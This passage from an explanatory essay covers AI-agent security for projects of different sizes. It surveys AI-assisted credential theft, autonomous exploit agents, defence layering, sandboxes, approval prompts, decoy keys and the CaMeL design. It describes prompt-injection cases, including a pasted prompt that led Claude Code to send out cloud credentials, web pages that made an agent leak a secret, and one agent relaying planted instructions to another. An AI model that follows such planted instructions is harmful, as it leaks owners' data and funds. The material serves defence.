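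Google reported a much broader campaign in September. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems. The attacker used an AI chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a search for other people's credentials in under six hours, and collected thousands. Google also found a separate server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

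At that point Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by November it had. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that found flaws in web applications, wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement. The model in the 2025 browser-extension test, by contrast, couldn't produce a working exploit. Google added that current attack tools generally give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect.

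This system looked for flaws in popular applications, whereas Carlini and colleagues had predicted that AI would make rarely used ones worth attacking. Cheaper labour doesn't remove the advantage of an exploit that works on thousands of sites. But security companies are less likely to notice attacks on obscure programs, so the prediction could still be coming true.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the closest known example of breadth and depth together. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using one method with slight changes for each company. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

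Another criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. An app with fifty users could easily have been among them. Anthropic concludes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because everything connected to the internet is a potential target. That is fair for searches like this one, which cover whatever is public. But it doesn't follow that an attacker will spend a long time on an obscure project, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

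### Where human effort still limits attackers

In the operations Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Chinese-speaking group had AI agents examine organisations around the world, but its members focused their own hands-on work on victims in China. They may have preferred those victims, but their time was also more limited than their agents' time.

Stolen AI accounts take the least work to turn into money. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers offering access at up to 70–90% below normal subscription prices. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions a software architect who received an unexpected $25,000 bill. If the thief resold all of that usage at a 70–90% discount, they made $2,500 to $7,500, comparable to the assumed takings from the law firm.

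Herley's argument suggests that prices should fall when many thieves can steal the same thing automatically. But Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, when Google saw more sellers but also more buyers.

Attackers are among the customers for stolen API keys because good models and computing power cost money, which Google considers one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks. Some avoid that cost by running their attacks on a victim's key, as the Russian-speaking criminal did. He gave up the money he could have made by selling the key, but the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. This makes an ordinary API key more valuable, and keys have also become cheaper to steal.

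Other valuable things are still hard to find when they are rare. Carlini and colleagues had a model look for sensitive material in a million images from the web. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 contained real private financial information. At about one cent per image, the search would cost $10,000, or more than $800 for each useful image. Herley described the same problem for human attackers. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce the cost to about $8 per useful image, which might be worth paying even if the model were no more accurate.

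### What defenders need to keep up

Defenders can use AI too. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, argues in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) that they will have to, because attackers now exploit known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. AI also creates work for defenders. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one.

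Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, models how much extra defence a rise in attacks requires. Older mass attacks repeat one technique, so against a given target they usually all fail or all succeed. Lohn considers what happens if AI makes every attempt different. If an attempt has probability p of getting past any one defence, and there are n independent defences, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is:

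L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

This is the earlier formula for repeated injection attempts, with pⁿ as the success rate. The table gives L when each defence stops 90% of attempts.

| Number of defences | 100 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 8 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Three more defences make up for a thousandfold increase in attempts. This is encouraging for defenders, because they only have to add a few defences when an attacker multiplies his attempts.

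The result depends on the defences failing independently, which is hard to arrange for an agent. A polite request hidden in a bug report might get past both the developer's injection detector and the model's training for the same reason, so the two together would protect her little more than one. A thief with her leaked API key can bypass every rule in her harness. Lohn also notes that extra layers can slow people down and annoy them, which matters more to a single developer than to a bank.

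Lohn's model also covers attackers who learn from failure and don't have to break the same defence twice. The defender has to catch them while they are still trying. If there are 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is less than 5%. But an attacker who practises on his own copy of a popular harness can make most of his mistakes where the defender can't see them.

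An attack's chance of success also depends on how fast the attacker is relative to the defender. If both become ten times faster, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but there is time for more attacks. If only attackers become faster, defenders have less chance to respond. METR's stolen key was in use for about three weeks. If an owner takes that long on average to discover an intruder, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, a one-hour intrusion like the one Sysdig observed has a 99.8% chance of finishing unnoticed. If discovery takes an hour on average, the chance falls to 37%. Small projects are probably near 99.8%, because nobody is watching them most of the time.

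### Which attackers does low visibility still put off?

Obscurity protects a project less than it used to, but how much less depends on the attacker. It never deterred thieves who collect credentials in bulk. AI lets them search more places and raises the price of some of what they find.

The biggest change is likely to come from extortionists. They used to ignore small law firms because they couldn't tell from outside whether the files were worth an hour's work. Now they could break in first, have a model read the files, and contact the firm only if the model found something it would pay to keep private. No published case shows criminals doing this to large numbers of small agent owners. But the estimated costs suggest that it is or soon will be profitable, so the lack of cases isn't very reassuring.

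A project that holds nothing of interest to spies is still fairly safe from them. But cheaper labour lets spies work further down their target lists, to small suppliers and advisers they would once have skipped.

Obscurity has never protected the developer from a former colleague who knows her file names and clients, but the colleague's not knowing how to attack an agent may have. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning from November that one freely available AI tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

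Being hard to reach still helps against all of these attackers, however cheap their labour becomes. The agents that attackers used against METR in May spent much of their effort on its public systems. A project with no public server, inbox or issue tracker gives such agents far less to attack. The law firm can't do without a public inbox, because its clients need to email it.

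## What protection does a project need at its level of risk?

An owner can make attacks less likely to succeed or limit the damage from those that do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better training and safeguards keep lowering the chance of failure, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. No training makes a model immune to a persistent attacker, so a good way to judge a safeguard is to assume the attacker already controls the model's output and work out what they still can't do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term *effective blast radius* for the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place.

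| Safeguard | What still holds if an attacker controls the model's output | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | He reaches only what the agent's own accounts can reach | Misuse those accounts |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A stolen credential allows few actions and soon expires | Use it for those actions until then |
| Keys outside the model's view | He can't copy the key | Have the agent make calls that use it |
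| Sandbox | The agent's code can't touch the rest of the computer | Read or damage whatever is inside |
| List of permitted destinations | Data can't go straight to an unlisted site | Send it through a listed one |
| Approval for risky actions | The action waits for a person | Make the request look routine |
| Spending limit | The bill stops at the limit | Spend up to the limit |
| Decoy credentials | Using a decoy raises an alarm | Finish before anyone responds |

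### Accounts and keys

If the developer gave her assistant its own mailbox and a GitHub account with access to only one repository, most of what she wants to protect would be out of an attacker's reach. She could also suspend the assistant without locking herself out, and she could tell from her logs which of them did what.

OpenAI advises companies to avoid long-lived or shared keys and to issue credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. It also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. A token may keep working in another service after the task ends, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way.

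Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code keeps a GitHub token out of the agent's reach when it runs on Anthropic's servers. The agent's sandbox contains only a credential for a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays the agent's requests. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code only to the branch its owner chose, and then attaches the real token to the request. An attacker could still have the agent send bad code to that branch, but couldn't steal the token to use elsewhere.

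### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the agent's code can use. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls for coding agents. The sandbox should block connections to arbitrary sites, changes to files outside the project folder, and any change to the agent's own configuration files. The last control matters because a line planted in a configuration file can later run a command outside the sandbox.

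NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. A harness can inspect the command an agent requests, but not what that command does after it starts another program. The limits also have to apply from the beginning. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the folder.

In a test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read a file of Amazon credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Better detection of planted text would have helped little, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

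The February 2026 experiment by Lan and colleagues shows how network limits compare with warnings in the prompt. In the experiment, instructions in web pages led a small open model to leak a secret. The 480 runs covered 16 combinations of where the instructions were (the page's title, hidden description, body or link text), how the agent reached the page (directly or through redirects), and whether the instructions asked for the secret in one request or in four fragments. In 120 more runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

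The researchers then tested defences on one combination, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to leak data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to treat web text as data | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking the web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious domains and addresses | 83% | 0% |
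| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

With the list of permitted domains in place, the model followed the attacker's instructions in every run but leaked nothing. The test made this result almost certain, because the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list. Lan and colleagues note that real attackers can use compromised sites or redirects from trusted ones. The warnings might also work better on a stronger model. But the experiment does show that the block, unlike the warnings, didn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

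The two text filters are harder to assess because it isn't clear why a filter that inspects finished requests would change how often the model tried to leak the secret. Attackers can also get around such filters by splitting the secret across several requests, though this made the attack fail more often. In the main experiment, the first request contained recognisable secret data in 97% of single-request runs but only 26% of fragmented ones.

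Claude Cowork's list of permitted sites failed because it allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including an attacker's. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as permitting every function it offers. It fixed Cowork with a proxy that forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's key. The original failure was in a proxy Anthropic had written itself, while the established isolation software held up. This is a good reason for a small project to use an existing sandbox instead of building one.

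### Checking the details of each action

A list of permitted sites won't stop a fraudulent refund, because the refund goes through a service the agent is supposed to use. Mellafe Zuvic tested a check for this kind of confused-deputy attack. The three toolkits he examined (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit) don't include such a check by default.

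In the main test, a model output contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default setup made the change in a simulated business, and LlamaIndex had the same gap in a companion test. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same request through ScopeGate, a program he had written, which blocked it because the account was not on the merchant's approved list.

ScopeGate allows a call only if the owner has listed the tool, the restricted values are on approved lists, and any payment is below a set limit. Some calls also need a code that prevents the action from being repeated. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any request that causes an error. No language model is involved in the decision or in writing the lists, because an attacker who manipulated the model could get their own account approved.

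None of 48 prepared attempts to disguise an unauthorised request worked, and all ten legitimate calls went through. In a 40-round test, an AI attacker that was given the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. If those attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Writing the tests exposed a bug in an earlier version that let an amount that was "not a number" past the payment ceiling. These are small tests by the tool's own author. No such check can recognise a fraudulent payment that stays within the approved accounts and amounts.

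The check matters most for owners who use low-cost models. In Mellafe Zuvic's separate comparison of 27 models, the 12 low-cost ones attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

### Asking a person

An approval step protects the owner only if she reads what she approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command, which the software would never have run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

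Owners might do better than 13.6%, since Anthropic was promoting the automated check and the testers had no code of their own at risk. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts. They do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when the decisions are few and worth reading.

The automated check can also fail. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study and 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

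A sandbox makes approvals more useful by making them rarer. Anthropic cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% when it let the agent work freely inside one. The developer could let her assistant read, search and draft without asking, and require her approval only for refunds, releases and messages to new recipients. Each request should show her the full address, the attachments and the amount. NVIDIA also warns against remembering an approval, because permission she gave for a legitimate change could later apply to an attacker's change.

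### Spending limits and decoys

A spending limit at the service provider works even after a thief has taken the key, because the provider refuses requests once the limit is reached. An alert is weaker, since somebody has to react to it, but it can still prevent most of the loss. If the thief who used METR's key spent the $600,000 of credits evenly over three weeks, revoking the key after one day would have prevented about 95% of the loss.

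A decoy credential, or *honeytoken*, is a fake key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends placing decoys among the secrets that attackers look for, so that any use of one reveals the intrusion. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for decoys inside an agent's context. If the model can see *m* real keys and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, then:

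chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With two real keys, eight decoys and a β of 5%, the chance of detection is 76%. If the owner moves the real keys out of the model's view, the attacker can take only decoys from the model, and the chance of detection rises to 95%.

Chauhan and Revankar call this a simple modelling assumption, because an attacker who can tell which key the agent really uses will avoid the decoys. Evidence about AI attackers is also unsettled. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that the effect of decoy servers on them depends sharply on whether they expect deception. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare decoys with an equally secure system that has none, so some apparent benefits may come from the other security measures. Decoys take little effort to set up, but a project should add them after the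 safeguards that block attacks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps owners decide when an agent can work unsupervised. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

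The rule builds on the lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also includes changing things. It therefore also covers an assistant that can issue refunds or delete code without sending data anywhere.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private details. It therefore asks for confirmation before every booking or payment and opens only web addresses from trusted sources. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

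The rule is quick to apply, but an owner can satisfy it and still have weak protection. The developer's assistant needs all three properties to answer customers, so she would have to approve its messages, and the study of paid testers shows how unreliable human approval can be. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions.

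### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent can keep all three properties if the untrusted text it reads cannot influence its next action. In what Willison calls the Dual LLM pattern, one model sees only the owner's request and controls the tools, while another reads the untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The planning model writes a short program before any model reads the untrusted text, and ordinary software then runs the program.

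Suppose the developer asks for a summary of the newest bug report, with a copy sent to a colleague. The planned program fetches the report, has the reading model summarise it, and emails the summary to the colleague. An instruction planted in the report to forward a client contract might spoil the summary, but the program has no step that opens the contract. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states as a formal result that an injection can make an answer wrong but can't add a tool call.

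A wrong answer can still do harm if it is used as the recipient or amount of a payment. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The developer could prohibit the agent from sending anything taken from a contract to someone who isn't a permitted reader.

Even labels can miss a leak. If the program chooses between two standard replies based on what a confidential note contains, an attacker who sees the reply learns something about the note, even though the reply includes none of its text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels don't prevent this if they track only the data.

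CaMeL makes agents less useful and slower. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on multi-step professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AttriGuard* found that agents using CaMeL took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as undefended agents.

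Some requests are hard to plan in advance. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another defence based on planning first, gives the example "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that the user wants a payment, but can't identify the correct account without reading the email. A request to deal with whatever has come in is harder still, because the planner can't identify the steps needed.

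In a simulated workplace with 949 attacks per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5's was zero even without CaMeL. For an owner using a leading model, CaMeL therefore makes the agent somewhat less useful and adds little measurable protection against fixed attacks. The benefit could be much larger against an attacker who adapts.

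The attacks that still succeeded all exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first agent treated the database text as data, but then included it in a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the message as its user's instructions and sent the email. Passing data through a separate channel stopped every attack in the simulated workplace, but it reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

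CaMeL is probably worth its overhead for an agent that does predictable, high-stakes work, such as publishing releases. For a general assistant, separate accounts and limits on each action add less overhead and interfere with fewer tasks.

### A procedure for choosing safeguards

An owner can work out what her project needs in six steps.

1. List the data, credentials and powers that the agent can reach. Include accounts that a password-reset email would open, and what the project's users could lose.
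2. Mark which trifecta conditions hold, and note any harmful action that needs no data to leave.
3. Rate how easily a stranger could find the project and, separately, how valuable it would look to him.
4. Name the plausible attackers, including people who already know the project.
5. For each attacker, estimate the yearly loss by multiplying likelihood by harm.
6. Choose safeguards that reduce the largest losses, then repeat the estimate with them in place.

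For the fifth step, the likelihood can be split into two parts:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Even a rough estimate based on guesses can show which safeguard helps most. But an average is a poor guide to a loss the owner couldn't survive, so she should limit that harm first, even if it seems unlikely.

The table applies the procedure to three imagined projects. All the dollar amounts in it, and the probabilities behind them, are illustrative.

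| | Private experiment | Public agent with an open inbox | Evaluator of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | New mailbox, test files, one API key | Customer mail, contracts, power to reply and give refunds | Access to unreleased models, confidential results, large API budgets |
| Trifecta conditions | Untrusted content and outside communication | All three | All three, unless staff separate the work |
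| Discoverability | Low | High | High |
| Visible value | None | Moderate | Very high |
| Plausible attackers | Automated key thieves | Key thieves, mass mailers, pranksters, extortionists, perhaps a rival | All of these, plus organised criminals, spies and insiders |
| Yearly loss at first | $700 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Yearly loss with safeguards | $1 | $110 | About $120,000 |

#### A private experiment

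A hobbyist testing whether an agent can plan a holiday gives it an API key and a new mailbox, but no personal files. Nobody knows the project exists, so the main danger is that the key leaks into a public repository or a log and a bot finds and steals it.

Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening in a year. If the key has no spending limit and the thief runs up $14,000, as happened to the Brazilian tyre shop, the expected loss is $700. A $20 limit reduces it to $1. The hobbyist can then let the agent browse freely without approving each step, because a hijacked agent would have almost nothing to take. This holds only while the accounts are disposable. If he forwards his own mail to the new mailbox or uses it to recover another account, the project becomes riskier and needs more protection.

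#### A public agent with an open inbox

Suppose the developer's application becomes popular and she publishes a support address that her assistant answers. The assistant still has her contracts and can give refunds. She expects 200 crude injection attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding and causing $20,000 of harm. That is an average of 0.2 successes and $4,000 of harm a year. She also sees a 10% chance that a rival or extortionist will make 20 tailored attempts, each with a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $50,000 of harm. This adds $1,000 to the expected annual harm.

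A detector that halved every attack's success rate would save her $2,500 a year. She could save more by moving the support agent to its own mailbox, letting it see only the orders of a customer whose identity the harness has verified, and allowing refunds only to the original payment card, up to a daily limit. If these changes reduced the harm from any successful attack to $500, her expected loss would fall to $110, even if attacks succeeded as often as before.

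The agent would then be less helpful, since it couldn't compare one customer's problem with another's or use her private notes. She could do that work herself, or give it to a second agent that can't contact customers.

#### An evaluator of unreleased models

An organisation that tests AI models before release is easy to find, and its published reports reveal what it has access to. Its agents also run models whose behaviour nobody knows well yet, so it should treat their output as untrusted.

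Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of reaching the most sensitive material and causing $20 million of harm. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If internal barriers kept nine out of ten of these intruders to less sensitive data, where the harm is $500,000, the expected loss would fall to about $120,000 a year. The evaluator could therefore justify spending several hundred thousand dollars a year on security.

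That conclusion depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If the true chance were 0.5%, the barriers would save less than $90,000 a year, which might not pay for one security specialist. But much of the harm would fall on the AI companies that shared their models, and perhaps on the public, so the evaluator can't decide alone to accept the risk. It also can't learn the true chance from experience, because one serious breach could end its access to models.

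The evaluator should therefore assume a skilled attacker. It needs separate systems for public services, ordinary research and sensitive models, with different credentials for each. An agent that reads the open web should have no route to the sensitive systems. Staff should require independent approval for moving confidential results. They should also practise stopping an agent and revoking its access, as OpenAI recommends before an agent gets broad freedom to act.

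### The minimum for every project

Automated attacks also hit unimportant projects, so even a hobbyist needs some protection. The minimum is a separate account for the agent, a login on anything reachable from the internet, and no working keys in public code or in files the agent doesn't need. Every paid key should have a spending limit, or an alert if the provider offers no limit. An agent that runs code should do so in a sandbox that can connect to only a few approved network destinations. The agent's owner should block or personally approve any action she can't undo, and keep a list of the agent's credentials so she can revoke them quickly.

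Most of this takes effort only once. Dedicated security staff, penetration testers, internal barriers and constant monitoring are expensive to maintain and make sense mainly for projects that a patient attacker would target. The developer with a public inbox falls in between, so she needs tighter limits on her agent but not a security department.

METR's response to its two 2026 incidents includes both kinds of measure. The last column of the table is a judgement about who else would benefit.

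| METR's change | Problem it addresses | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alerts where possible, and monitoring for unusual use of keys | Nobody noticed the stolen key for about three weeks | Every project, at least in a simple form |
| Shorter-lived credentials and narrower permissions | A stolen credential can keep working and reach too much | Every project |
| Closing old systems it no longer needed | Each one gave attackers another way in | Every project |
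| Clearer rules about METR credentials on outside machines, and security reviews before researchers publish an application | A researcher's own server exposed a METR key | Any team whose members set up their own agents |
| A separate environment for public applications | A public query tool could reach unpublished data | Any project with both public services and private data |
| A security lead, more outside testing and regular threat-modelling reviews | Attackers had singled METR out | Likely targets |

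Neither these changes nor the internal barriers that had already limited the damage in March depend on a model resisting manipulation. METR also worked to eliminate needless alerts, since staff who see constant false alarms are likely to overlook a real one.

### When to assess the risk again

An assessment goes out of date when the agent changes. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data or freedom to act, or when it runs in a different place. Some of these changes happen without the owner's involvement. For example, an update may let a connector change records it could previously only read, so the owner should block the new function until she has reviewed it. A new model also calls for a review because it may be easier to mislead than the old one.

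Publicity can attract new attackers, so the developer should also reassess her assistant before announcing a product launch, a large investment or a well-known client, and before any expected press coverage. That gives her time to move her contracts and replace old keys. She should also reassess it when a colleague who knows the set-up leaves.

A project's owner should act on a warning or an attack before fully assessing it. After receiving a tip in May, METR turned off most of its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. An owner who does the same should check each service before restoring it. This check would have kept METR from restoring its faulty query tool.

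A supplier's breach can expose an agent even if nobody has attacked the project itself. *Composio Security Incident*, by the agent service Hyperagent, explains what its customers had to do after an incident at Composio, a supplier that connected their agents to other services. Neither company could invalidate API keys that customers had entered by hand, so each customer had to revoke the old key at every affected service and create a new one. This is much easier with an up-to-date list of the agent's credentials.
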